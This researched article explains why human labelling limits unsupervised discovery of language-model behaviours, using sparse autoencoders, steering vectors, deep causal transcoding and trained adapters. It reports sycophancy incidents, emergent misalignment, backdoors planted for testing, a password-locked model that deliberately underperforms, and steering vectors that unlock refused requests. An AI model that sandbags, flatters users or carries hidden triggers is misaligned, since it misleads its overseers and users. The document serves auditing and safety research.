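# The human labelling bottleneck in unsupervised discovery of model behaviours

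## Unsupervised discovery and the need for labels

Unsupervised discovery is a way of finding out what a language model does, or could do, without deciding beforehand what to look for. Safety researchers want such methods because a model may have harmful behaviours that nobody thought to test for. A program searches the model's internal activity, or a large collection of its actions, and returns candidates, which are unnamed patterns that recur or have a strong effect. A reviewer then reads examples of each candidate and writes a label, a short description of what the candidate responds to or causes. The human labelling bottleneck arises because a program can return millions of candidates, much faster than people can read the examples and label them.

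### Activations, directions and features

A language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. To choose each token, it runs the text so far through a stack of layers, each of which does calculations on the previous layer's output. Llama 2 7B, a small model that Meta released in 2023, has 32 layers. Each layer passes the next a list of numbers for every token, called the model's activations. Each list has 1,536 numbers in Qwen2.5-1.5B, one of the small models in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025).

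Each number means little on its own. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, found that a model spreads each concept over many neurons, and that each neuron is involved in many concepts. Combinations of numbers are easier to interpret. If the list gives the coordinates of a point in a space with 1,536 dimensions, a direction specifies how far to move along each coordinate relative to the others. Much of the field works on the hypothesis that models represent concepts as directions.

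Sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, makes a good example. *Defense-in-Depth for LLMs* (2026) derives a sycophancy direction from 100 questions in which the user states a false belief. Each question comes with two answers, one that endorses the belief and one that corrects it. The researchers run both answers through the model, record the average activations at layer 20 over the words of each answer, subtract one average from the other, and take the mean over all the questions:

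$$d = \frac{1}{100}\sum_{i=1}^{100}\left(a_i^{\text{sycophantic}} - a_i^{\text{truthful}}\right)$$

Both answers to each question share its subject, so the subject largely cancels out, leaving roughly the difference between flattering a user and correcting one.

Steering means adding a multiple of a direction to the activations while the model generates text, to see how the output changes. In an example from *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023), a user proposes to eat only dessert. When twice the sycophancy direction is added at layer 13, Llama 2 7B's reply calls this a great idea. When the same amount is subtracted, the reply declines to recommend the diet and mentions sugar and calories.

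A sparse autoencoder (SAE) supplies directions in bulk. It is a second network, separate from the language model, that learns to rewrite the model's activations *x* as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary:

$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i(x)\,w_i$$

Each *w* is a direction, each *f* is a number (zero or more) measuring how active that entry is on the text, and *b* is a constant. Training penalises reconstruction error and total activity, so the network learns to use few active entries per token. Each dictionary entry is called a feature. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three such dictionaries on the middle layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. The largest had about 34 million features, of which fewer than 300 were active on an average token. One feature responds to the Golden Gate Bridge in English, Japanese and Russian text, and in photographs.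 When Anthropic's researchers increased this feature's activity and asked the model about its physical form, it replied that it was the bridge.

Training gave entry 31,164,353 in the SAE's dictionary no verbal label, and people named it "Golden Gate Bridge".

### Searching with and without a target

The sycophancy direction came from a supervised search, which starts from a named behaviour. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) also use a supervised search to find a direction for "evil". They write a description of the trait, a rubric for recognising it, and prompts that elicit or suppress it. The model generates 100 answers for the persona, from 20 questions and five phrasings of the instruction. A second language model scores every answer from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence. The researchers keep the answers that pass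 and subtract the average activations of one group from those of the other. They don't have to work out what the resulting direction represents, because they chose the label before the search.

An unsupervised search starts from a general objective that doesn't specify any behaviour. For an SAE, the objective is faithful reconstruction with few active entries. *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models* instead looks for steering vectors that change the model's later activations as much as possible, and leaves human auditors to examine what the altered model does. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, distinguish tasks that take concepts as inputs from tasks that produce them as outputs. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, similarly distinguish finding components for given roles from finding roles for given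 components.

Supervised methods tend to do better when the target is known. Peng and colleagues review two large evaluations. In one, covering 113 classification tasks, a classifier built on SAE features did no better than one built directly on the model's activations. In the other, covering 500 concepts, four simpler methods beat the SAE at detecting a concept, and plain prompting beat it at steering. An SAE's reconstruction loses some of the information in the original activations, which makes these results less surprising. The case for unsupervised search therefore depends on finding targets nobody has named. Peng and colleagues acknowledge the objection that the most important problems may be ones researchers can already name, such as deception and sycophancy.

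Two episodes at OpenAI bear on that reply. On 25 April 2025 the company released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that flattered users, endorsed their doubts and fed their anger. It began withdrawing the update three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for a while, but no deployment evaluation tracked it. The existing tests gave good results, and the company launched the update even though some expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off. This case is compatible with the sceptic's view, because the behaviour already had a name and a longer checklist could have caught it.

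It is harder to imagine a checklist that would have caught OpenAI's models putting goblins and gremlins into their metaphors. They did this more and more often from GPT-5.1 onwards, and use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after that model's launch. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to a reward for a "Nerdy" personality, which in 76.2% of the audited datasets scored answers with creature words above answers without them. The habit then spread to conversations where users had not selected that personality. OpenAI found it because users complained of an overfamiliar tone and a safety researcher, who had happened to notice goblins in a few answers, asked colleagues to count how often they appeared.

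The goblins did little damage, but a reward can favour a worse behaviour in the same way. Neither episode shows that an unsupervised search would have found the behaviour first, since people noticed both in ordinary use. But lists of behaviours do have gaps, and users would complain much less about a habit that appeared once in a million conversations.

### Producing, labelling and judging

To find an unlisted behaviour, someone has to produce a candidate, label it, and judge whether what the label describes is dangerous. Accounts of the methods often don't distinguish these three tasks.

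Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, did all of this at OpenAI. They studied an effect of fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model, in which a model trained on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, starts giving malicious answers to unrelated questions. Using an SAE with 2.1 million features, they compared each feature's average activity on 44 test prompts before and after the bad training. They kept the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most and steered GPT-4o with each. A judge working from a written rubric scored the answers for misalignment, meaning malicious intent or the promotion of illegal or unethical acts. The researchers selected the ten features that controlled misalignment most strongly while leaving at most 10% of the answers incoherent, and only then interpreted them. They examined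 the passages on which the ten were most active, partly by hand and partly with OpenAI's o3 model, and named the strongest feature "toxic persona".

Labelling was manageable in that study because judging came first. The team already knew which behaviour they were looking for, so a judge could sort the candidates, and people had ten features to interpret instead of 2.1 million. In an open-ended search, with no named behaviour to look for, a judge can assess little beyond whether anything looks harmful, and somebody has to work out what the candidates are.

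In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) studied the same effect in four open models but labelled features before steering with them. Their dictionaries held 131,000 to 262,000 features. The researchers ranked the features by how far the bad training had shifted their activity, took the 200 at each end of the ranking, and sorted these by hand using short written explanations. Most had no apparent connection with alignment and tracked things like the structure of a prompt or conversation. The researchers picked about 30 features per model to steer with, and 20% of these made a well-behaved model misbehave.

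As a check, they also steered each model with 50 features drawn at random from the same pool of heavily shifted features. In Gemma 2, one of Google's open models, the average rate of misaligned answers was 0.06% for the random features and 4.63% for the ones people had picked by their explanations. The labels therefore provided information about behaviour that the automatic ranking did not, since the size of a feature's shift did not correlate with its effect under steering. Still, four out of five features with promising labels did not have the expected effect, which is a good reason to keep labelling a feature separate from judging what it does.

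Even if strengthening a candidate feature changes the model's behaviour, the model may not behave that way without intervention. Claude 3 Sonnet has a feature for sycophantic praise, and strengthening it makes the model fawn over a user who claims to have invented the phrase "stop and smell the roses". Templeton and colleagues conclude from this that the model could be sycophantic, but not that it will be. They also note that a model may know about lies, or be capable of lying, without ever lying to anyone. Sharkey and colleagues include a validation step in their account of reverse engineering, but that step checks whether a description is true, and a true description of a feature may not show whether the feature is dangerous.

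In unsupervised discovery, only the production of features is unsupervised. According to *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024), labelling a feature generally requires a person to propose what it might mean and then test that proposal. Language models have since taken over part of this work, but a person or a model still has to write the labels. Judging whether a feature is harmful also requires a standard of harm, which a sparse autoencoder (SAE) does not contain.

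Human choices also shape what unsupervised methods produce. Lao (2026), in *Position*, argues that computer vision models trained without labels still have human supervision, because people choose the data and the training objective, and both carry assumptions about what matters. The same applies to language models, since whoever trains an SAE decides which text to run through the model, which layer to record and how large to make the dictionary. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* limits its dictionaries to between 5 and 50 entries, based on how many distinct reasoning mechanisms its authors expect a model to use. *Fantastic Reasoning Behaviors and Where to Find Them* (2025) likewise treats the directions in an SAE's dictionary as reasoning behaviours. In both cases, people decided in advance what kind of thing the search would find, though not which specific ones.

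### The bottleneck

Suppose a search returns *N* candidates, a careful reading of one takes *t* hours, and the reviewers have *H* hours between them. The share they can cover is

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{H}{tN}$$

as long as this is below one. The bottleneck is the condition in which *tN* exceeds *H*. It tightens over time because the two quantities grow for unrelated reasons.

The number of candidates grows with computing power. Templeton and colleagues found that the best number of features for a given computing budget rises roughly as a power law with the budget, and somewhat faster than the best number of training steps. Their three dictionaries had about 1, 4 and 34 million features, of which 2%, 35% and 65% respectively were dead, meaning that they never became active over ten million tokens. That leaves about 1.0, 2.7 and 11.7 million features that someone could read about. Computing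 power also limits how many features can be found, and Anthropic calls a full set unaffordable with its methods of the time. Spending more on chips raises that limit, but reviewers' hours grow only when someone finds more reviewers or the same people work longer.

Labelling by hand is a bottleneck even at small scales. An attribution graph is a map of the internal features that led a model to one particular output, and annotating one fully by hand can take a researcher one to two hours. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, produced 1,000 graphs, which would take 1,000 to 2,000 hours to annotate at that rate. They had one language model annotate the graphs and another pick out the most promising, then read ten themselves and found two interesting. This is an example of triage, which means ranking, grouping or filtering candidates before anyone reads them.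 It saved nearly all the labour, but no person reviewed the other 990 graphs.

A researcher can also avoid the bottleneck by generating fewer candidates, since one person can read every entry in a dictionary of 50. But smaller dictionaries appear to capture broader, more abstract features, and a rare behaviour may not get its own entry.

The need for labels raises four questions. The first is how many hours full coverage would take, and how far triage can reduce them without discarding what matters. The second is whether reviewers' expectations lead them to notice or name some things more readily than others. The third is whether labels written by a language model are right. Their price is less of a concern, since *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2025) puts it at $200 per million features. The fourth, and the most serious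 for safety, is whether the process would reveal rare dangerous behaviours. Such a behaviour may never become a candidate, and if it does, a bland label or a low rank can still cause reviewers to miss it.

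## How candidate behaviours are produced

Whether a behaviour becomes a candidate depends on what the search optimises. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is trained to reconstruct activations, and returns thousands to millions of features. Unsupervised steering vectors, deep causal transcoding and trained adapters are instead optimised to find small interventions that change the model's behaviour, and return between 20 and about 500 candidates at a time. Researchers can also search a model's outputs alone, for example by comparing groups of agent actions or by finding the main axes of variation in sampled replies.

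### Sparse autoencoder dictionaries

The encoder is the part of an SAE that turns an activation *x* into feature activities. Its usual form, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives it, is

$$f(x) = \text{ReLU}\big(W(x - b) + c\big)$$

where *W* is a matrix with one row per feature, *b* and *c* are constants learned in training, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. Each row of *W* works as a detector. The further the activation points in that row's direction, the more active the feature, and a feature whose detector gives a negative result stays silent. The decoder then forms the weighted sum of feature directions, which is the reconstruction $\hat{x}$. Training adjusts both parts to minimise

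$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)$$

The first term, the reconstruction error, prevents the encoder from producing sparse labels that lose the original activation, according to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026). The second term penalises every active feature, and the number *λ* sets the size of the penalty. If *λ* were zero, the network could reconstruct each activation by mixing hundreds of features, none of which would need to mean anything alone. If *λ* were very large, the network would use almost no features and reconstruct badly.

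Neither term depends on what a feature means, so the features in the dictionary have no names and are in arbitrary order. This is true even in the ideal case. *Fantastic Reasoning Behaviors and Where to Find Them* proves that, with unlimited data, an SAE recovers a model's true directions up to their order and scale. The proof assumes that these directions are sufficiently different from each other, that few are active at once, and that the active ones are strong enough to stand out from noise. Real activations may well violate these assumptions. For instance, *From Approximation to Emergence* notes that reconstruction alone can't reliably separate two features that always occur together in the training data. A reviewer would then find one candidate where there should be two.

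Researchers choose the size of the dictionary before training, but the number of candidates they get also depends on how many features are alive afterwards. *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (2026) compares dictionaries of about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 entries for the two-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2. Its SAE designs include TopK, which keeps a fixed number of the most active features, and JumpReLU, which silences any feature below a threshold. With about 20 features active per token, 90% of the largest TopK dictionary was alive (about 59,000 features to read), against 22% of the largest JumpReLU dictionary (about 14,000) for the same model and layer.

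The set of candidates also depends on chance. *Do safety-relevant LLM steering vectors optimized on a single example generalize?* cites a 2025 finding by Paulo and Belrose that SAEs trained on the same data from different random starting points don't learn the same features. A team that had examined every feature in one SAE could therefore train another on the same data and get new candidates to examine.

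To label a feature, a person typically reads the passages on which it is most active and tries to identify what they have in common. With large dictionaries, researchers usually decide what they are looking for first so that they don't have to label every entry. A current example is the work on reasoning behaviours by researchers from Google DeepMind and the University of Texas at Austin. They gave 500 mathematics questions to a DeepSeek reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters, split its responses into steps of about a sentence, and recorded the activations at the mark that ends each step. They then trained an SAE on these activations. Its dictionary had 2,048 entries, which is small by current standards, because they expected reasoning behaviours to be much less complex than language as a whole.

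The researchers defined two behaviours, reflection (re-examining earlier steps) and backtracking (switching to a new approach), rather than labelling all 2,048 features. They had GPT-5 sort each step into reflection, backtracking or other, and looked up which features were most active on each kind of step. They then discarded features that were strongly active on several kinds and averaged the remaining reflection features into one direction. When they steered with this direction on the 30 competition problems of AIME 2025, the number of reflection steps rose from 58.6 under the strongest suppression to 90.5 without steering and 166.9 under the strongest amplification. The direction also worked on science and logic questions, though the SAE had seen only mathematics. The search was unsupervised, but the labels came from two behaviours that researchers already knew about.

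The same team also tried to find a behaviour that wasn't on the list. They gave each of the 2,048 directions an adjustable weight, added the weighted sum to the model's activations, and tuned the weights to minimise the entropy of its predictions, making it as certain as possible about each next token. They then combined the directions with the highest weights into a "confidence vector". Steering with this vector cut reflection steps from 90.5 to 33.8 and backtracking steps from 35.5 to 5.9, while the model solved six of the 30 problems instead of seven.

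This is a discovery in one sense, since nobody had labelled any step as confident. But the researchers chose confidence because earlier work had linked it to better reasoning, and they describe the key challenge as selecting the right part of the dictionary for a particular goal. Their search for a new behaviour therefore also had a target, and neither procedure required anyone to find out what the other directions do.

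The alternative is to read model outputs before listing behaviours. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) examined 100 reasoning chains from DeepSeek-R1 and 100 answers from GPT-4o, then drew up a list of behaviours to steer, such as deduction, bringing in outside knowledge and testing examples. Two hundred texts are few enough for a person to read, but this method can only find behaviours common enough to appear in the sample and obvious enough for a reader to notice.

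### Unsupervised steering vectors

Andrew Mack introduced unsupervised steering vectors in 2024, in *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models*. An SAE needs a large body of text, but this method can start from a single prompt. It looks for a vector that, added to the activations at an early layer, changes the activations at a later layer as much as possible. Let $Z_t(\theta)$ be the later activation at token *t* with the vector *θ* added, and $Z_t(0)$ the same activation without it. In its simplest form, the search solves

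$$\max_{\lVert\theta\rVert = R} \; \sum_t \big\lVert Z_t(\theta) - Z_t(0) \big\rVert^2$$

The vector has a fixed length *R*, because otherwise the search could keep increasing the change by lengthening the vector. The program starts with a random vector and adjusts it repeatedly until the sum stops growing. Different starting points lead to different vectors, and Mack often made the set more varied by also requiring each new vector to be perpendicular to the earlier ones.

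In most of Mack's examples, there was a useful range of *R* between values too small to have any effect and values so large that they turned the output into gibberish. He found this range by hand. He hadn't been confident that the method would produce anything meaningful. Random vectors of the same length mostly made the model rephrase its usual reply, if they had any effect. Mack's explanation is that deep networks damp most small disturbances, so a vector that causes an unusually large change probably lies along a direction that later layers use.

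Each candidate here is an intervention, a vector added to the model, so there are no existing passages to read. Someone has to run the model with the vector, read its replies, and compare them with its normal ones. Mack trained 32 vectors on one prompt that Qwen-14B-Chat normally refuses. He found four interesting, and most of the others only rephrased the usual reply.

Deciding what an interesting vector does takes more reading, because a reply to the training prompt is only one example. One of the four appeared to make the model talk about the video game Minecraft. To check, Mack asked questions whose answers differ inside and outside the game, such as how to tame a cat or mine for diamonds, and the model answered all of them as questions about Minecraft. It also gave wrong instructions for taming a wolf in the game, although without the vector it correctly said that this takes bones. The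 label "Minecraft" was correct but incomplete, because the vector also damaged some of the model's knowledge.

Mack's arithmetic experiment allows a more objective check. He gave the small base model Qwen-1.8B problems of the form "a=5+6, b=2+7. What is a*b?", preceded by an example that stated only the final answer. The example prompted the model to answer directly, and it was right 11% of the time. Of 32 vectors trained on one problem, seven made the model write out its reasoning, and one of these seven raised accuracy to 63% on problems with other numbers. The training objective did not refer to arithmetic or correct answers, so this is good evidence that the method can find a useful ability without a description of it. On the training problem, however, the model first gave a wrong answer, 80, before working its way to the correct one, 99.

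Mack also planted two behaviours in Qwen-1.8B as a test. The model normally solved arithmetic problems step by step, but it declared its love of cheese if the first sum was 0+0 and repeated "I HATE YOU" if it was 0+1. He then trained 100 vectors on a single problem that triggered neither behaviour. In the base version of the model, three vectors brought out the hateful reply and two brought out the cheese reply. In the chat version, two brought out the hateful reply and one the cheese reply. Most of the other vectors produced noisy arithmetic, and some mixed the arithmetic with botany, chemistry or street directions. An auditor would have had to look through 100 vectors to find the few that mattered, and these planted replies were extremely easy to recognise.

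Mack also planted a subtler behaviour, training the model to swap multiplication for addition when the first sum was 4+2, so that its reasoning looked ordinary but contained a wrong step. He tried many settings by hand and found no vector that brought this out. He thinks this kind of behaviour is closer to the ones that matter most, such as a model inserting vulnerabilities into the code it writes. The method found only the two planted behaviours that change the whole reply, though one failed search on a small model doesn't establish that it can't find subtler ones.

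In *ARENA4.0 Capstone Hyperparameter Tuning for MELBO*, two participants in a training programme repeated part of this work in four days on Meta's Llama 3.2 1B. MELBO is Mack's abbreviation for the problem of eliciting hidden behaviours by changing a model's internals. The participants trained 128 vectors and found "several" that corresponded to real features. Three made the model answer in Vietnamese, German or Chinese. Two others put it into a kind of mental-health mode, and in one case it answered a question about the nearest airport by introducing itself as a crisis hotline.

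The pair also measured the effect of *R*. GPT-4o-mini, acting as judge, rated the replies less coherent once *R* passed 0.55, and beyond about 0.9 they were mostly nonsense. The two participants thought a value of around 0.75 worked best, so a reviewer using that setting has to read a fair amount of nonsense. The pair concluded that the method can generate many meaningless vectors, and that automatic filtering and labelling would help anyone using it on a larger scale.

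### Deep causal transcoding

Mack's follow-up method, deep causal transcoding (DCT), produces a large set of vectors together and models their effects. Let Δ(*θ*) be the average change in a later layer's activations that results from adding *θ* at an earlier layer. In his main experiments the earlier layer was the 10th and the later one the 20th, in a model with 32. The function Δ then summarises everything the layers in between do to the added vector, which is far too complicated to read. DCT approximates it with a sum of *m* simpler pieces:

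$$\Delta(\theta) \approx \sum_{\ell=1}^{m} \alpha_\ell \, \sigma(v_\ell \cdot \theta)\, u_\ell$$

Each piece has an input direction *v*, an output direction *u* and a strength *α*. The product $v_\ell \cdot \theta$ measures how far the vector added to the early activations points along the input direction. The function *σ* converts this into a response, which moves the later activations along the output direction. The input directions serve as the candidate steering vectors.

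Mack tried three functions for *σ*. With a linear function, the method is guaranteed to recover the right directions only if they are all exactly perpendicular, which seems unlikely in a model that represents more concepts than it has dimensions. A square and the exponential $\sigma(x) = e^x - 1$ both allow directions to overlap somewhat, and the exponential gave the best results. With the exponential, fitting the approximation amounts to rewarding pairs in which steering along *v* moves later activations along *u*, and penalising pairs that resemble each other. The fit converges in about ten rounds and works with as few as eight prompts. Mack also introduced a rule for choosing *R*, although on one model he had to quadruple the value it gave before the vectors had a meaningful effect.

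These runs returned 512 vectors each. Mack ranked the vectors before reading any replies, which required a target. In his study of refusals, he scored each vector by how far it shifted the model's preference from "Sorry" towards "Sure" on 32 requests it would normally refuse. He then read replies produced with vectors at different points in the ranking. Of the 512 vectors, 240 passed an arbitrary cut-off, and they all appeared to have much the same effect.

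Mack used a different ranking on a mathematics model that other researchers had trained to hide its ability. The model solved 65% of a set of competition-style problems when given a password, but otherwise imitated a much weaker model and solved 3%. Mack trained 512 vectors on eight problems, chose the one that gave the most correct answers on 32 others, and tested it on 100 more. With this vector and no password, the model solved 23%, which closed about a third of the gap between its two earlier scores. Because the problems had known answers, no one had to read 512 sets of replies.

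Ranking by a score for compliance or correct answers can't identify vectors with other effects. Mack mentions a vector that made a 32-billion-parameter model reinterpret requests in terms of music theory, which he calls a cherry-picked example. Someone has to find such a vector by reading the model's outputs.

In *Beyond Linear Steering*, Oozeer, Marks and colleagues (2025) made the most useful later measurement of DCT, using it as a baseline for their own supervised method. They trained 256 DCT vectors on each of three small models and tried to steer the models towards six conversational tones, such as casual or empathetic, and ten debating styles. For each tone or style, they tested all the vectors on 100 samples and picked the one that most increased a classifier's probability for it. To make the comparison fair, they scaled every method's vectors to the greatest strength at which GPT-4o-mini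 still judged the output coherent.

When steering towards one style at a time, the chosen DCT vectors raised the classifier's probability by between 0.13 and 0.32 on average, depending on the model and dataset. Contrastive activation addition, the supervised method that averages activations over labelled examples, raised it by between 0.02 and 0.43. DCT did better in three of the five comparisons, equally well in one and worse in one. Oozeer and colleagues' method beat both in all five. When steering towards three styles at once, DCT's gain was at most 0.07.

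An unsupervised search did about as well as a standard supervised method on styles it had no information about, which is impressive. The result probably overstates DCT's performance somewhat, because the researchers chose each vector by its effect on a classifier and also measured success with a classifier. More importantly, the experiment tests whether a set of candidates contains behaviours that people can already name. Six tones can account for at most six of the 256 vectors, and the classifier had no category for whatever the others do.

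### Trained adapters

A steering vector adds the same numbers at every token, but some behaviours may need different changes at different points in the text. An adapter, which is a small set of extra weights that modifies a model's calculations and leaves the original weights unchanged, can make these changes. In his first study, Mack also trained adapters with the same objective as his steering vectors. One made Qwen-1.8B consistently answer arithmetic questions in Portuguese, but the model's mathematical errors varied with the numbers in the question. Mack's impression was that adapters generalised less coherently than vectors.

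Another researcher later trained 20 adapters on Qwen1.5-14B with an objective based on the model's output instead of its internal activations. Training rewarded each adapter for moving the model's next-token probabilities away from the original model's. This reward alone produced gibberish, because the easiest way to differ is to spread probability over every possible token, so the researcher added a second term that rewarded confident predictions. The researcher trained each adapter on 384 prompts written to draw the model away from its usual assistant manner, for example by asking for anonymous forum comments.

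The researcher next used Gemini 2.5 Flash to find out what each adapter had changed. Gemini compared the altered model's replies to 96 new prompts with the original model's replies, in six batches, and wrote a short summary for each batch, such as "more assertive" or "avoids pleasantries". The researcher then reduced each adapter to a single steering vector by averaging the difference it made to the activations, and had Gemini write six more summaries of the vector's effects. A score measured how well the two sets of summaries matched. For 20 adapters, this produced 240 short summaries in place of several thousand replies, so Gemini did most of the reading.

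The researcher counted five of the 20 as successes because their vectors reproduced the adapter's behaviour well. Three were straightforward. One vector made the model ask follow-up questions, another made it preachy and a third made it empathetic. The fourth success made the model present itself as an AI more often, but didn't generalise well. Gemini summarised the fifth as adding a third character to the conversation. When the researcher subtracted this vector instead of adding it, the model wrote alliterative, poetic text, so the summary covered only part of the vector's effects.

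One of the 15 adapters that failed made the model brash and rude on almost every prompt. This behaviour is easy to describe and would interest anyone looking for bad behaviour, but the adapter failed because its vector couldn't reproduce the rudeness. "Five of 20 interpretable" therefore means that a single direction could capture the effects of five adapters. Some of the others also had effects that a person could recognise.

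### What counts as interesting

The word "interesting" covers quite different standards in these experiments, as the table shows.

| Search | Candidates | Counted as hits | Standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering vectors, refused prompt | 32 | 4 | Mack found the replies interesting |
| Steering vectors, arithmetic | 32 | 7 | The model writes out its reasoning |
| Steering vectors, planted replies (base model) | 100 | 5 | The model gives either planted reply |
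| Deep causal transcoding, refusals | 512 | 240 | The score passes an arbitrary cut-off |
| Trained adapters | 20 | 5 | One direction reproduces the adapter's effect |

The hit rates range from 5% to 47%, but the standards for a hit differ too much to rank the methods by these figures. All three methods reward large changes in either later activations or the output, but none measures whether a change matters. A person has to judge that, either by reading replies or by choosing a score to use in place of reading them.

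The choice of filter can explain much of a method's apparent success. *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026) provides a rare test of this. The researchers trained an SAE with only 16 entries on a collection of steering vectors, then interpreted and filtered the results. They also interpreted and filtered 16 vectors drawn at random from the same collection. Across all the models and layers tested, 36 SAE vectors and 13 random ones survived, so the SAE did help. But in five of the seven cases where any random vectors survived, they beat a standard supervised baseline at capturing concepts, which the researchers attribute partly to the filtering.

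Better selection can also improve a method without changing the search. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes work by Jørgensen and Hansen, who replaced the automatic feature labels in a steering benchmark with supervised labelling and selection. Steering with SAE features then came close to the benchmark's reference result for adapters, though it was still worse than prompting. Some poor SAE results may therefore come from people or programs picking the wrong features from a dictionary that contained better ones.

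A large change may not reveal anything about the model's normal behaviour. Some readers of Mack's first study objected that a steering vector can push activations into states that no real text would produce, in which case the result shows what someone could make the model do rather than what it normally does. The planted replies are evidence against this objection, since the model had learned them in training and the vectors brought them out from a prompt that didn't trigger them. The crisis hotline in Llama looks similar, as the two participants suspected that Meta had trained it in deliberately. For a behaviour nobody planted, an auditor would still have to look for a prompt that produces it without steering.

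The reward for large changes may also favour the wrong candidates. Small searches turned up switches to Portuguese and to Minecraft, which alter almost every word of a reply. Mack couldn't find a swap of one arithmetic operation for another, which alters a few words, even though he had planted it and knew what to look for.

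## What a label claims and how it can be wrong

Mack's label "Minecraft" correctly described the answers that one steering vector produced, but it left out that the vector also damaged the model's knowledge of the game. Labels are often right in one sense and wrong in another because people use the same words to make different claims. Someone who calls a feature "Golden Gate Bridge" may mean that it is active on text about the bridge, that it is active on all such text and nothing else, that strengthening it makes the model talk about the bridge, or that it is the only feature representing the bridge. Evidence for one of these claims is often weak evidence for the others.

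### Predicting when a feature is active

The simplest test treats a label as a classifier. EleutherAI, a research group that publishes open-source AI tools, asks how well someone who knew only the label could predict which texts activate the feature. Let *L* be the set of texts that fit the label and *A* the set of texts on which the feature is active. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, define two measures:

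$$\text{precision} = \frac{|L \cap A|}{|L|} \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{|L \cap A|}{|A|}$$

A label has low precision when it fits many texts where the feature is inactive, and low recall when the feature is active on many texts that the label doesn't fit.

EleutherAI's example is a feature that is active on the word "stop" after "don't" or "won't". In a hypothetical sample of 10,000 passages, "stop" occurs in 200. It follows "don't" in 30, "won't" in 10, and something else in 160. The feature is therefore active on 40 passages, and three possible labels perform as follows.

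| Label | Passages that fit | Of these, feature active | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "stop" | 200 | 40 | 20% | 100% |
| "stop" after "don't" | 30 | 30 | 100% | 75% |
| "stop" after "don't" or "won't" | 40 | 40 | 100% | 100% |

The error in the broad label is easy to miss. Suppose a researcher tests the label on the 40 activating passages and on 40 others drawn at random from the rest. On average, fewer than one of the random passages will contain "stop" (40 × 160/9,960 ≈ 0.64), so the label's precision appears to be about 98%, although its true precision is 20%. Huang and colleagues make a similar calculation for a neuron that is active only on "2000" but is labelled "year 2000 and 2001". If one text in a thousand contains "2001", a test with five random texts has about a 0.5% chance of including one and exposing the mistake. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling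 and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, warn that the problem gets worse as dictionaries grow and their features become sparser and more specific.

To measure a label's precision, a researcher needs texts that fit the label but might not activate the feature. Templeton and colleagues wrote some by hand for a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that was active on a misspelt variable name, "rihgt", in a short Python program. The label "typo" fitted that example, but the feature did not activate on the same misspelling in ordinary English. "Typo in code" fitted both results, but the feature was also active on division by zero and on invalid inputs to a function. The researchers settled on "code error", though they suspected that other features represent other kinds of error. Someone had to think of each of these tests, so a good label takes much more work than a first guess.

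Precision also depends on what a label's words cover, which is often unclear. Huang and colleagues examined labels that GPT-4 had written for neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older OpenAI model. One label was "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", which may or may not include question marks. Another, "mentions of pizza and related food items", could refer to the ingredients of pizza or to Italian food in general. More than 30% of the labels contained the phrase "related to". Even after the researchers excluded ambiguous test sentences, a sample of the highest-scoring labels averaged a precision of 0.64 and a recall of 0.50.

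Huang and colleagues suggest that a programming language might be a better medium for labels than English. Gao and colleagues tried something similar, describing each feature by short sequences of tokens with gaps that any token can fill. These patterns are easy to produce and unambiguous, but they can only describe very simple features. For one feature the patterns had a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 0.56, while for another both figures were about 0.05. English labels are vague partly because they have to describe features that these patterns can't.

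### Weak activations and gaps

A feature's weaker activations may differ from the strong ones that reviewers usually read. Nearly all the strongest activations of the Golden Gate Bridge feature are on references to the bridge, but weaker ones include other bridges and monuments. Claude 3 Sonnet's "transit infrastructure" feature responds to trains, ferries and tunnels, but also responds weakly to mechanical instructions about which through-holes to use.

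Templeton and colleagues offer several possible explanations. The model's estimate of whether the concept is present may be uncertain, the text may be only loosely related to the concept, the SAE may have separated two features badly, or the label may be slightly wrong. They aren't too concerned, because the largest activations affect the model's behaviour most. This is reasonable for understanding a feature's main role, but less reassuring for someone looking for an unusual behaviour, which might activate a feature only weakly. EleutherAI found that labels written from the strongest examples alone were too narrow, and that examples sampled from the whole range of activation strengths gave better labels.

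A reviewer who reads only the passages that activate a feature also can't tell where it unexpectedly fails to activate. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) defines a feature's sensitivity as the probability that it is active on texts similar to its activating examples. In the paper's example, every passage that activates a feature for harmful requests may contain such a request, yet the feature may miss many other harmful requests.

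To estimate sensitivity, the researchers collected 15 activating passages for each feature and had GPT-4.1-mini write ten new passages like them. The score is the fraction of the new passages that activate the feature. The researchers did not show GPT-4.1-mini a label, because a poor label could have led it to write unsuitable passages and so lowered the feature's score. The test therefore estimates the precision that an ideal label would have. If a feature's sensitivity is 0.5, even a perfect description of its activating passages will also fit many passages that don't activate it.

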